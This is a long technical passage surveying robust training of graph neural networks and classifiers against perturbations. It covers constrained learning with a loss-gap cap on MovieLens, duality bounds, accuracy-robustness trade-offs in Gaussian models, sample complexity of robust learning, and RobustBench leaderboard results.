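The MovieLens data set contains 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. Cerviño and colleagues linked films by the correlation between their ratings. They replaced S with S + ES + SE, where E is a random matrix of size at most ε, so that weakly connected parts of the graph change less than strongly connected ones. With C = 0.25 and ε = 0.2, the cap was 0.05. They trained each network for 20 epochs and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data into 90% for training and 10% for testing.

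The effect was much larger with two layers than with the one-layer networks described earlier. The table gives root mean squared errors in rating points:

| Size of the change | Ordinary training | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.858 | 0.848 |
| 0.0001 | 0.858 | 0.827 |
| 0.01 | 0.862 | 0.828 |
| 0.1 | 0.940 | 0.832 |
| 0.2 | 1.123 | 0.848 |
| 0.5 | 2.033 | 0.950 |

At the largest change, the ordinary network did worse than predicting 3 for every film, since that prediction is never wrong by more than 2 points. The capped network's error was less than half as large, although training used changes no larger than 0.2. The difference of 1.08 points is well above the reported spreads over the ten splits, which were 0.51 for the ordinary network and 0.16 for the capped one. On the original graph, the capped network was slightly more accurate, but by much less than the spread.

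The capped network's error falls from 0.848 to 0.827 when the change to the graph grows from 0 to 0.0001, then stays almost the same up to 0.01. With one layer, it falls from 0.870 to 0.842 in the same way. This is hard to explain. These networks' output varies continuously with the graph, so a change of 0.0001 should hardly matter when one a hundred times larger makes little further difference. The clean figures may come from a different evaluation or a different set of trained networks, but Cerviño and colleagues don't discuss the drop.

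In the two-layer result, the cap reduces the gap at size 0.5 by about 90%, whether the error at 0 or at 0.0001 is used as the clean error. The one-layer result is more sensitive to this choice, with a reduction of 56% using the error at 0 and 38% using the error at 0.0001.

The one-layer result is also doubtful because ordinary training seems to have met the constraint already. At size 0.2, the ordinary one-layer network's error was only 0.01 above its clean error. The cap applies to a different loss, smooth L1, which is half the squared error for errors below 1 and grows linearly above that. By a rough conversion, the gap in this loss was also about 0.01, well below the cap of 0.05. If the constraint was already met, λ should return to 0 and the two methods should give similar networks. The lower error at size 0.5 may come from early epochs in which λ was positive, or from chance.

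### When the cap rewards a higher clean loss

A model can reduce the gap by lowering its perturbed loss or by raising its clean loss. Consider two models and a cap of 0.05:

| Model | Clean loss | Perturbed loss | Gap | Meets the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.12 | no |
| B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.04 | yes |

Here the constraint excludes model A even though it is better on both the original and the changed graphs, so a small gap doesn't make a model good.

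Training makes this mistake when λ exceeds 1.25, because model B's Lagrangian, 0.40 − 0.01λ, is then lower than model A's, 0.30 + 0.07λ. While λ is at most 1, a model that is worse on both losses can't have a lower Lagrangian, because neither loss has a negative weight. Above 1, the weight on the clean loss, 1 − λ, is negative, so raising the clean loss lowers the Lagrangian if the perturbed loss stays the same. The algorithm sets no upper limit on λ.

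If the method finds the true optimum, tightening the cap by a small amount t raises the lowest achievable clean loss by about λt, where λ is the value at which the multiplier settles, and loosening the cap by t lowers that loss by about the same amount. Tightening also reduces the gap by t, so the perturbed loss changes by about (λ−1)t. When λ is above 1, a tighter cap therefore makes both losses worse. A developer who sees λ settle above 1 should loosen the cap, or limit λ to 1 and accept that the network may not meet the cap.

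The MovieLens runs probably stayed below this point. With a step size of 0.05 and 20 updates, λ can reach 1 only if the violation averages 1.0, and even the ordinary two-layer network had a perturbed loss well below 1 at perturbation size 0.2 by the end of training. Cerviño and colleagues don't report the final λ, but it was probably small. If so, a modest share of perturbed graphs was enough to produce the large improvement.

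### What the duality theorem covers

The algorithm works on the dual problem, which is to minimize the Lagrangian over all models for each λ, then find the λ that makes this minimum as large as possible. The resulting value, D*, is at most P*, the lowest clean loss among models that meet the cap. The difference P* − D* is called the duality gap and is unrelated to the robustness gap.

If A and B are the only models available, P* is 0.40, because only B meets the cap. The lower of the two Lagrangians is highest at λ = 1.25, where both equal 0.3875, so the duality gap is 0.0125. Both models minimise the Lagrangian at this λ, although A violates the cap. A Lagrangian close to P* therefore does not prove that the trained model meets the cap, and a developer has to measure the gap between clean and perturbed loss on fresh data.

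Using model A for a randomly chosen eighth of users and model B for the rest would close the duality gap, with a clean loss of 0.3875 and a robustness gap of exactly 0.05. A single model could do the same if it behaved like A on a suitable eighth of the inputs and like B elsewhere. The theorems that allow non-convex losses rely on this idea. They assume that the class of models is decomposable, meaning that it permits such splicing. They also assume that the distribution of inputs is non-atomic, meaning that no single input has positive probability, so that the inputs can be divided in any proportion.

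*Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (Chamon and Ribeiro, 2020) assumes convex losses, but the gap between clean and perturbed loss isn't convex. For example, if the loss is squared error, the correct answer is 0, and the model outputs a on the perturbed graph and b on the original, the gap is a² − b², which is convex in a but concave in b. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) covers classification with non-convex losses if the distribution of inputs for each label is non-atomic and the closed convex hull of the model class (all weighted averages of the models, and their limits) is decomposable.

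Cerviño and colleagues assume a finite number of possible targets, a non-atomic distribution and a convex class that contains the networks, but they don't list decomposability. Their bound is

P* − D* ≤ (λ* + 1)Lξ

where L is the steepest slope of the loss, and every function in the larger class is within ξ of some network. λ* is the best dual variable for that class under a slightly tighter cap, which some function in the class must be able to meet. With L = 1, λ* = 0.5 and ξ = 0.01, the duality gap is at most 0.015. A factor of 2λ* + 1 would seem safer, since an error of ξ in the outputs can shift both losses and so change the robustness gap by 2Lξ. That factor does appear in their convergence theorem.

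ξ is probably not small for these networks. As defined in the paper, a network with the usual nonlinear function doubles its output when its input doubles, and so does any average of such networks. No combination of them can match one network on small inputs and a different one on large inputs, so the hull isn't decomposable. A larger class could be decomposable, but it would also contain functions that ignore the changed graph and always use the original one. These functions have no robustness gap, so the cap does not raise the minimum loss and λ* is 0. The bound then reduces to Lξ, and the only remaining difficulty is how closely a real network can approximate such a function.

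The theorem also assumes a strongly convex loss, which curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Smooth L1 doesn't meet this assumption because it is linear for errors above 1. *Strong Duality Relations in Nonconvex Risk-Constrained Learning* (2023) removes some of the earlier restrictions by proving a zero duality gap for non-convex losses in both classification and regression, including problems with constraints on CVaR. These results apply to choosing among functions, so a developer who trains a network of fixed size still has to account for ξ.

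The convergence theorem requires training to minimise the Lagrangian to within a fixed precision before each update of λ, which one epoch of gradient steps may not achieve. Chamon and Ribeiro acknowledge that their guarantee no longer holds when training simply alternates between gradient steps and dual updates, although they obtained good results by updating the dual variables once per epoch.

### An average gap is weaker than stability

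Stability limits the largest change in the output over all inputs, but the cap limits only an average change in the loss. If the loss rises by 1.0 for 5% of users and stays the same for the rest, the gap is 0.05 and the network passes. Gains can also offset harms. If the loss rises by 0.5 for half of the users and falls by 0.5 for the other half, the gap is zero. A single user's prediction can also change greatly without affecting the loss. If the true rating is 3 and the prediction changes from 4 to 2, the absolute error stays at 1.

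The converse does hold. If the output changes by at most Cε for every input that occurs, and the loss has a slope of at most L, then the gap is at most LCε. Cerviño and colleagues describe their constraint as modifying the stability definition to apply on average over the data. A user who cares about the average can reasonably prefer this constraint, since the worst input may never occur.

*On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) develops this argument theoretically. It studies how the change in output depends on the data as well as on the graph, whereas most earlier analyses bound the largest possible change. The relevant property of the data is its second-moment matrix, which records how large the values at each node tend to be and how they vary together. For example, if a link joins two films that hardly anyone rates, changing it may matter a great deal for some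 conceivable input but very little on average.

Cerviño and colleagues cap the average gap over randomly changed graphs, so the cap gives no protection against somebody who chooses which links to alter. It also applies only to the distribution of changes used in training. For example, meeting a cap of 0.05 with ε = 0.2 doesn't establish that the gap would be below 0.025 with ε = 0.1.

### Caps on other quantities

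Capping the perturbed loss itself avoids the perverse choice between models A and B. With a limit of 0.43, model A passes and model B fails. The Lagrangian is then clean + λ · (perturbed − 0.43), which never gives either loss a negative weight. Chamon and Ribeiro use this form for images of clothing. Their ordinary network was 93.5% accurate on clean images, but it misclassified every test image when an attacker could change each pixel by 0.04. Capping the loss on attacked images made the network more robust but less accurate on clean images. However, the developer must choose a limit that some model can meet.

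Chamon and Ribeiro also propose capping the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a model's predicted probabilities before and after a change to the input. This divergence can be computed without knowing the correct answers, and errors in opposite directions can't cancel. It is also jointly convex in the two predictions, so it avoids the non-convexity of the gap in loss. But a model can be more consistent and still less accurate on both the original and changed inputs, so this cap may also select model B.

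They applied this cap to each training example separately, with a dual variable for each. The task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Reversing the recorded gender changed about 8% of an ordinary network's predictions on the test set. After training with the cap, more than 99% of predictions were insensitive to gender. The dual variables also show for which people the cap is hardest to meet, which a single average gap can't show.

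*Learning Stochastic Graph Neural Networks with Constrained Variance*, by Gao and Isufi, caps the variance of the output when links appear and disappear at random. If the average variance over the nodes is at most V, then the mean squared deviation of the output from its expected value is at most t with probability at least 1 − V/t. With V = 0.1 and t = 1, this deviation is at most 1 in at least 90% of random graphs. A small variance, like a small gap between clean and perturbed loss, makes the output consistent but doesn't guarantee that it is accurate.

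Variance is the mean of the squared output minus the square of the mean, and this subtraction makes the variance constraint non-convex. To obtain a duality bound, Gao and Isufi replace it with two constraints, a lower limit m on the mean output and an upper limit s on the mean squared output, which together keep the variance at or below s − m². In their experiments they set m = 0 and s = 0.5, so the constraints mostly limit the size of the output, to a typical value of about 0.7, which would be very restrictive for raw ratings from 1 to 5.

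They tested the method on a simulated network of 50 nodes in five communities, where the task was to find which community a signal had started in. When links failed at random, the constraint kept average accuracy about the same and reduced its spread. When many links failed, the version with two separate constraints had lower average accuracy than a direct cap on variance, but also a smaller spread. On MovieLens, the constraint reduced the spread of the rating error and slightly reduced the variety of films recommended. In their analysis, the lower variance comes from flatter filters, which are less able to distinguish similar patterns. The filters in the simulation did become flatter as the cap tightened.

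None of these constraints guarantees anything about every input the network might receive. Velasco, Rychtenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Graph neural networks and non-commuting operators*, obtain such a guarantee by limiting the filter coefficients. Suppose that multiplying by S or by the changed matrix Ŝ never makes an input longer. Then the difference between S² and Ŝ² is

S² − Ŝ² = S(S − Ŝ) + (S − Ŝ)Ŝ

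which is at most twice the size of S − Ŝ. In the same way, the k-th powers differ by at most k times that size. A filter's output therefore changes by at most |h₁| + 2|h₂| + 3|h₃| + … times the size of the change in the graph, for every input of length 1. For the filter 0.5x + 0.3Sx + 0.2S²x, the factor is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, so a change of size 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.07.

To prevent amplification from layer to layer, Velasco and colleagues also require the absolute values of the coefficients that feed each output feature to add up to at most 1. The bounds for the separate layers then add. Two layers that each contain this one filter have a combined factor of 1.4, whereas the general bound for graph neural networks grows exponentially with depth. Velasco and colleagues enforce the limits with a fixed penalty, as Feng, He and colleagues (2019) do in *Graph Adversarial Training* for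 harmful changes to the values at the nodes. A penalty may leave a limit unmet, but a developer can check by computing the factor from the trained coefficients, without any data.

Limiting the coefficients also restricts what the network can compute, because no output feature can then be longer than the longest input feature. For example, a user who gives 20 films a rating of 4 supplies an input of length 18, but predictions of 3.5 for all 1,682 films would have a length of 144, so the output would need rescaling. The guarantee covers every input, but in a synthetic regression test the constrained network explained 65.4% of the variance in the answers, about three percentage points less than the unconstrained network's 68.7%, though Velasco and colleagues describe this as no effect on performance.

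## What worst-case robustness costs in accuracy and data

When Velasco and colleagues limited a network's coefficients to protect it against every input, the network explained about three percentage points less of the variance. Adversarial training on small photographs lowered clean accuracy by about ten points. Such a loss may be unavoidable, even for a developer who knew the data distribution exactly. It may also come from too few examples, an unsuitable model or imperfect training, in which case better resources would reduce it. Simple cases help to separate these explanations because one can write down the best possible classifier for them.

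### A gap without a trade-off

In the two-class model of Robey and colleagues described earlier, each class follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1 and a centre 2 units from the origin. This time the classes are equally common, and an adversary can again move any input by at most 1 unit.

The best classifier for clean data picks the nearer centre. Only an input's position along the line through the centres matters, and the classifier makes an error when this position is more than two standard deviations from the centre of the input's own class, towards the other class. That happens for 2.3% of inputs.

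The most harmful change moves an input by 1 straight towards the other centre. Random variation of one standard deviation in that direction is then enough to cause an error, and the error rate rises to 15.9%. No other classifier can do better, because the adversary can apply the same shift to every input whichever classifier the developer picks. The shifted classes have centres at a distance of 1 from the origin, and even the best classifier for them errs on 15.9% of inputs. More data or a larger model therefore cannot lower this figure.

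Now suppose that inputs have 3,072 dimensions and that a developer is content to withstand 99% of the changes, drawn uniformly from the same ball. As in the earlier calculation for unequal classes, an input then needs a margin of only 0.042 instead of 1:

| Goal for each input | Inputs that miss the goal |
|---|---|
| Right without any change | 2.3% |
| Right on 99% of changes | 2.5% |
| Right on all changes | 15.9% |

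The same classifier is the best linear one for all three goals. Its robustness gap is 13.6 points, but the accuracy-robustness trade-off is zero. A developer who saw the gap and switched to adversarial training would use more computation without changing accuracy or robustness.

### Unequal classes move the boundary

A trade-off appears as soon as one class is more common. Let the positive class, whose centre is at position 2, make up a share π of the examples. The best boundary for clean data then lies at position

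ln[(1−π)/π] / (2m)

where m is the distance of each centre from the origin, here 2. For the worst case, Robey and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Dobriban and colleagues that amounts to replacing m with m − ε, because the adversary in effect brings each centre closer by ε. With π = 0.9 and ε = 1, the boundary moves from −0.55 to −1.10, further into the territory of the smaller class:

| Boundary | Clean error, larger class | Clean error, smaller class | Clean error, overall | Worst-case error, overall |
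|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.55 (best for clean data) | 0.5% | 7.3% | 1.2% | 8.7% |
| −1.10 (best for the worst case) | 0.1% | 18.4% | 1.9% | 7.0% |

The overall loss of accuracy is only 0.7 points, but all the added errors are in the smaller class. If that class consisted of patients with a disease, the robust classifier would miss 18% of them instead of 7%, even without an attack. An adversary with ε = 2 could make the two centres coincide, and the best response would be to assign every input to the larger class.

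Withstanding 99% of changes replaces m with 1.958 instead of 1, which moves the boundary by only about 0.01.

### Weak features that predict well

Tsipras and colleagues showed in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that a much larger trade-off is possible with equally common classes. Their example has one strong feature and many weak ones. In one version, the strong feature equals the correct label, +1 or −1, 95% of the time and the opposite label otherwise, and there are 900 weak features, each with a mean of 0.1 times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

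A single weak feature gives the right label 54% of the time. The average of all 900 has a standard deviation of 1/30, so it has the wrong sign in 0.13% of cases. A classifier that uses this average is 99.87% accurate, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

Suppose an adversary may change every feature by 0.2. This is too little to reverse the strong feature, but it shifts the mean of each weak feature from 0.1 to −0.1, so the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. The averaging classifier is almost always wrong under this attack, while a classifier that uses only the strong feature is still right 95% of the time.

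No cleverer combination of features avoids the problem. Consider any classifier with a clean accuracy of 99%:

1. In 5% of clean examples, the strong feature is wrong and only the weak features indicate the right label. The classifier's total error is 1%, so it can get at most a fifth of these examples wrong. In such conflicts it must nearly always follow the weak features.
2. The adversary takes an example whose strong feature is right and reverses the weak features. The result has the same distribution as a conflicting example from the other class, so the classifier gives it the other label at least four times in five.
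3. At most a fifth of these attacked examples keep the right label. They make up 95% of the data, so the worst-case accuracy is at most 19%. The remaining 5% of examples cannot raise this limit.

This trade-off is a property of the distribution, so more data cannot remove it, but it depends on the size of the attack. If each feature can change by only 0.03, the averaging classifier has a worst-case error of 1.8%, and relying on the strong feature alone would be a mistake.

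### Whether images allow both

The example applies to photographs only if an allowed change can make one class look like another. Yang and colleagues argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that it cannot. They measured the distances between differently labelled images in standard data sets and found them much larger than twice the usual perturbation limit. If whole classes are that far apart, no perturbed image can come from two of them, and a classifier that picks the class with the nearest possible image labels every allowed perturbed image correctly. On this view, the trade-off developers observe comes from their training methods and poor generalisation.

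However, distances within a sample are weak evidence for this conclusion. In the Gaussian example with 3,072 dimensions, two inputs from different classes are typically about 78 apart, because small differences in thousands of irrelevant directions add up. The classes would look very well separated in any sample of realistic size, compared with a perturbation limit of 1. Yet every classifier has a worst-case error of at least 15.9%, because points near an input can be more likely to belong to the other class, even if none of them appear in the sample.

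A better argument is that people still recognise most photographs after changes of the usual size, so the changed photographs must still contain the information needed to classify them correctly. A classifier much better than current ones therefore probably exists, but this does not show that training can find it.

### A trade-off in transformers with unlimited data

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studies a linear transformer, a simplified version of the network behind large language models. With its weights fixed, the model receives several labelled examples of a new two-class task and then must classify one perturbed input. Each task has two equally common Gaussian classes in a randomly rotated space.

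In this setting the features may have different variances. For a task in which the features vary independently, the best classifier for the worst case gives feature i a weight of

μᵢ / (λᵢ + τ)

where μᵢ is the feature's mean for the positive class, λᵢ is its variance, and τ is a number that grows with the perturbation limit and is 0 without an adversary. A clean classifier therefore relies heavily on a feature with a small variance, even if the classes differ little on it. Robust training reduces this reliance, because a small perturbation can wipe out a small difference.

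For example, suppose one feature has means of ±2 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has means of ±0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. With a perturbation limit of 1, τ comes to about 0.79:

| Classifier | Weight on the precise feature, relative to the other | Clean error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for clean data | 6.25 | 0.07% | 77% |
| Best for the worst case | 0.54 | 1.2% | 13% |

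Kumano proves that a deep enough linear transformer, trained adversarially on many such tasks, approaches the lowest possible worst-case error on new ones. With ordinary training, the error stays a fixed amount above that minimum even with unlimited tasks and examples, unless the features that distinguish the classes all have the same variance. In that case, ordinary training already gives the most robust classifier, as in the first Gaussian example. Kumano also proves that, under mild conditions, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy even in the limit of infinite data.

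These theorems cover only Gaussian tasks and linear attention. Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with standard attention on two-class tasks from photographs:

| Data set | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | Ordinary | 77.4% | 27.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial | 67.0% | 52.8% |
| Caltech-256 | Ordinary | 78.0% | 23.8% |
| Caltech-256 | Adversarial | 74.6% | 62.4% |

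The gains in accuracy under attack are clear, but the loss of 3.4 points in clean accuracy on Caltech-256 could be chance, because clean accuracies varied by 3 to 6 points between runs. Since the data are finite, we also cannot tell from these results how much of the loss is unavoidable.

### Why robustness can take more examples

Even where robustness costs no clean accuracy, it may take more data. Suppose an input has 10,000 features, each with a mean of +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and a standard deviation of 5. The developer does not know which class has the positive mean on which feature. Each centre lies at a distance of 100 from the origin, and an adversary may move an input by 50. As before, one classifier is best for both clean and perturbed data, but the developer has to learn its weights. The obvious method is to average n labelled examples, after reversing the sign of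 those from the negative class:

| Examples used | Clean error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | almost 100% |
| 10 | almost 0 | about 25% |
| 25 | almost 0 | 0.002% |

A single example is mostly noise, so most of the weights learned from it are wrong. On a fresh input, the errors in the 10,000 weights largely cancel, and the small amount of signal is enough to classify it correctly. An adversary can push every feature in the direction of its mistaken weight, which makes the errors add up. Averaging 25 examples removes enough noise to defeat the attack.

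In some families of problems, the extra data needed for robustness grows with the dimension. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) cites a 2018 result by Schmidt and colleagues on two Gaussian classes in d dimensions. Clean accuracy takes a fixed number of examples, while robust accuracy takes at least on the order of √d/log d. Kumano finds a similar difference for examples in a transformer's input, where clean prediction needs one example and robust prediction needs a number proportional to √d to come equally close to its own optimum. In these cases a developer can remove the loss of accuracy by collecting more data, which wouldn't be possible if the trade-off were built in.

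### When no classifier in the class can be learned

The results so far assume a particular distribution. Learning theory also covers guarantees that hold for every distribution, given only the class of candidate classifiers. The standard measure of a class's complexity is its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For clean risk, a class is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite, and ERM is then enough to learn it.

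Montasser and colleagues prove that any class with a finite VC dimension is also learnable for worst-case risk, but that the learner sometimes has to output a classifier from outside the class. This is called improper learning. A proper learner always outputs a member of the class, as when a developer fixes a network architecture and trains its weights.

Their counterexample has a VC dimension of at most 1, which is about as simple as a class can be. One version of it works like this:

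1. Take 300 inputs whose neighbourhoods do not overlap, all with the label +.
2. Every classifier in the class labels all 300 correctly. But each has a harmful change near exactly 100 of them, and no two classifiers share a harmful point.
3. The data distribution uses only 200 of the inputs, and the developer does not know which. The class contains a classifier whose 100 weak spots are all among the unused inputs, so its worst-case risk is zero.
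4. The developer sees 100 training examples and can avoid classifiers that are weak near any of them. The weak spots of the chosen classifier must then lie among the other inputs, about half of which are in use.

On average, at least 50 of the 200 inputs in use are vulnerable, so the average worst-case risk is at least 25%. The same construction works for a sample of any size, with three times as many inputs as examples. Montasser and colleagues combine these constructions into a single class that no proper learner can learn robustly, however much data it gets.

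In this example, an improper learner could let three different classifiers vote. Each harmful point causes only one of them to err, so the other two outvote that one. The vote assigns + everywhere and has a worst-case risk of zero, but no member of the class does that. The general improper method of 2019 can need a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension. This is an upper bound for one method, so it does not show that every learner needs that many.

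The counterexample should not alarm developers too much, because the weaknesses of trained networks are probably more regular than those it relies on. Its classifiers have isolated weak points at arbitrary places, and the training inputs give no clue to the weak points elsewhere. But the result does show that a class simple enough to learn from clean data may not be simple enough to learn robustly by minimising the worst-case loss on the sample.

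### Tolerating rare failures may not help

Ignoring a small share ρ of the changes to each input keeps isolated harmful points from counting as failures, but it does not always let a proper learner succeed. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023) prove this in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* for the quantile loss, which counts an input as a failure if more than a share ρ of its changes cause an error. For every tolerance ρ below 1, there is a class with a VC dimension of at most 1 that no proper learner can learn under this loss. The proof uses only uniform perturbations from an ordinary ball.

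The earlier construction can be adapted by making every classifier wrong on exactly a share ρ of each relevant neighbourhood, which is the most the quantile loss permits. Near some inputs, a classifier also errs on one more tiny region, which puts it over the limit. The developer again has to guess where these extra regions are.

The obstacle comes from the jump in the quantile loss. Let t be the share of changes on which a classifier fails, and let ρ be the tolerance. With the 0-or-1 loss, the CVaR that the probabilistic training algorithm minimises has no jump, because it rises steadily as t/ρ until it reaches 1. Raman and colleagues prove that ERM works for this and every other loss with a bounded slope in t, for any class with a finite VC dimension. Their bound on the number of examples grows as 1/ρ², apart from a logarithmic factor, so reducing ρ from 10% to 1% multiplies the bound by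 more than 100.

A developer can also keep the quantile loss and accept a slightly weaker guarantee. Suppose training minimises the share of inputs on which the model fails for more than 1% of changes, but the user can tolerate failure on up to 2%. With enough data, the resulting risk at 2% is almost as low as the best achievable risk at 1%. The proof uses a loss that rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the share of changes that cause failure rises from 1% to 2%. This loss lies between the two quantile losses, and its sample average is reliable because its slope is limited.

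By the same argument, a classifier that minimises the worst-case loss on a large enough sample will have a quantile risk almost as low as the best worst-case risk in the class. This guarantee holds for any distribution of perturbations, and its tolerance shrinks as the sample grows. Exact worst-case training can therefore protect against most perturbations even in a class where it cannot guarantee protection against all of them. Adversarial training of a deep network only approximates exact worst-case training, so the guarantee does not carry over directly.

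These findings are compatible with the theorem of Robey and colleagues, which is narrower than the statement in their introduction that probabilistically robust learning needs the same amount of data as ERM. They prove that for any ρ₀ between 0 and ½, some class exists where learning takes a number of examples proportional to log₂(1/ρ₀) for worst-case robustness, but a fixed number at any tolerance from ρ₀ to 1−ρ₀. Raman and colleagues give different classes, in which the tolerance does not help. Both results are correct, but neither predicts what happens for a typical neural network.

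The theorem's advantage is also modest unless ρ₀ is extremely small. For a tolerance of one in a million, log₂(1/ρ₀) is about 20. Montasser and colleagues showed that for some other classes, worst-case learning is impossible for proper learners with any amount of data, which is a stronger argument for a tolerance.

### What more data cannot remove in regression

For regression, Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, separate the unavoidable part of the error from the part that data can remove. They assume that the true function is smooth but has no particular form, and measure how far a prediction at the perturbed input is from the true value at the original input. For functions with a limited slope, the lowest squared error that any method can guarantee is, up to constant factors,

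r² + n^(−2/(2+d))

where r is the largest allowed perturbation, n the number of examples and d the number of input features. The second term is the usual error from limited data. The first does not depend on n.

Two inputs that lie 2r apart can both be perturbed to the point halfway between them. If the function has a slope of 1, their true values differ by 2r, so any single prediction at that point is wrong by at least r for one of them. Greater smoothness does not help, since this error occurs even when the function is a straight line.

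With one input feature and 1,000 examples, the data term is 0.01, and a perturbation of 0.05 adds only 0.0025 to the error. With a million examples, the data term falls to 0.0001 and the same perturbation accounts for nearly all of the error, so the attack matters more as the model improves. With ten features, the data term is still about 0.1 even with a million examples, so the shortage of data is a larger problem than the perturbation.

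Their method achieves this rate by fitting simple polynomials to the examples in small regions of the input space. If r is large, the width of these regions must be proportional to r, which is wider than is best for clean accuracy alone. A developer who prepares for a strong attack may therefore lose some clean accuracy here too.

Measuring worst-case risk normally requires extra data for a test set that was not used in training. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) derives upper and lower bounds on this risk from the training set alone, for support vector regression, a method that predicts a band of values, and for related optimisation problems. The bounds remain valid even if training included only a few of the possible changes to each example.

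### The best current accuracies

RobustBench is the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. It tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and also records the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. The leading model on CIFAR-10 is 93.68% accurate on clean images and 73.71% accurate when an attacker can change each colour value by up to 8/255. Another model, MeanSparse, was 75.28% accurate under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to its design reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

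ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and its usual perturbation limit is 4/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks a MeanSparse version of the Swin-L network first, with a clean accuracy of 78.80% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 62.12%. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports 79.7% and 62.3% for a Swin-L without MeanSparse on a random sample of 1,000 images. These differences are too small to distinguish the two models at that sample size.

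The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024, as Bunzel noted in July 2026. Stronger models may exist that nobody has submitted. The table compares the leaders with the best ordinary models:

| | CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 | ImageNet, limit 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy of the leading robust model | 93.7% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy under attack | 73.7% | 62.1% |
| Robustness gap | 20.0 points | 16.7 points |
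| Clean accuracy of the best ordinary model | 99.5% | 91.0% |
| Difference in clean accuracy | 5.8 points | 12.2 points |

The last row overstates the trade-off, because the ordinary models differ from the robust ones in architecture and sometimes in training data. Bunzel therefore also compared robust models with ordinary models of the same architecture, where published figures allowed it:

| Data set | Perturbation limit | Models compared | Average clean accuracy lost |
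|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length of 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per colour value | 41 | 7.9 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per colour value | 30 | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per colour value | 10 | 14.0 points |

These are averages over models from several years, and the ordinary models come from different sources with different training recipes. For ImageNet, Bunzel used the older of two sets of published accuracies, which probably makes the loss in accuracy look smaller than it is. That may be why one robust ImageNet model appears to be 0.39 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

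CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but spreads them over ten times as many classes. The large loss of accuracy from robustness on CIFAR-100 is consistent with a shortage of data, but also with a built-in trade-off, since finer classes are harder to keep apart. Comparing the two datasets cannot separate these explanations.

Other comparisons suggest that much of the loss in accuracy is not fixed. The average clean accuracy of new robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, while the best accuracy of ordinary models rose by only 3.5 points. In Reznik and colleagues' figures, a ResNet-101 with 45 million parameters has an accuracy of 71.0% on clean inputs and 42.2% under attack. A Swin-L with 197 million parameters scores 9 points higher on clean inputs and 20 points higher under attack. Both accuracies would be unlikely to rise together if current models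 were already at the limit of a built-in trade-off. The Swin-L also had a longer training schedule and stronger data augmentation, so its size may not explain the whole difference.

### What more data, parameters and compute can buy

One theoretical reason to expect robust models to be large is the law of robustness, which Bubeck and Sellke proved for a broad family of distributions and which More, Das and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Does Order Matter*. Under this law, a model that fits noisy training data almost perfectly, and whose output also changes slowly with the input, needs far more parameters than one that only fits the data. It needs on the order of n × d parameters, for n examples with d features. This comes to about 154 million for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and almost 200 billion for ImageNet, which is about a thousand times as many as Swin-L has.

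The ImageNet figure, which implies that current models are far too small, probably uses too high a value of d, because photographs vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests. The law also applies only to models that fit the noise in their training data, which a developer may not want. More and colleagues show that a smooth model of this kind can have a tiny worst-case loss on the training set, while its loss on new data is at least as large as the noise. Enough parameters therefore make smooth fitting possible but do not ensure robustness on new examples.

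*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) used 238 training runs on CIFAR-10 to fit formulas that predict accuracy under attack from model size, the number of training images and the quality of synthetic images. By these formulas, the previous record-holding model was too large for the compute used to train it. A better-balanced setup matched its robustness with 20% less training compute.

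One run that trained only on synthetic images from a generative model, using each image once, beat the previous record, which had relied on real photographs as well. The study's best model, which still leads the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, trained on 300 million synthetic images. RobustBench lists it as using no extra data, which suggests that the improvement came from using the standard training images better. Better training may therefore meet part of the apparent need for more data.

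Scale alone will not close the rest of the gap. The study predicts that reaching human robustness with 2024 methods would take thousands of years on a leading supercomputer, and that accuracy under attack will level off at about 90%. People did no better than that on attacked images in a small test, because some changes within the 8/255 limit altered what the picture showed. The assumption that the correct label stays the same is false for those images, so a model that gives the original label may be wrong.

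If the 90% estimate is correct, about 10 of the leading model's 26 points of worst-case error are unavoidable given the benchmark's choice of perturbation set. The other 16 are due to today's data, models and training methods. This division is rough because the estimate extrapolates well beyond the accuracies reached so far.

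## Is protection against most perturbations enough?

The leading robust model on CIFAR-10 still errs on 26% of images when an attacker can choose the perturbation. Protecting against most perturbations lowers accuracy less than protecting against all of them, so a developer may want to settle for it, but even rare failures can become likely over many perturbations. If 1% of perturbations cause a failure, the probability that at least one of 100 independent random perturbations does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With 300 perturbations, the probability is 95%.

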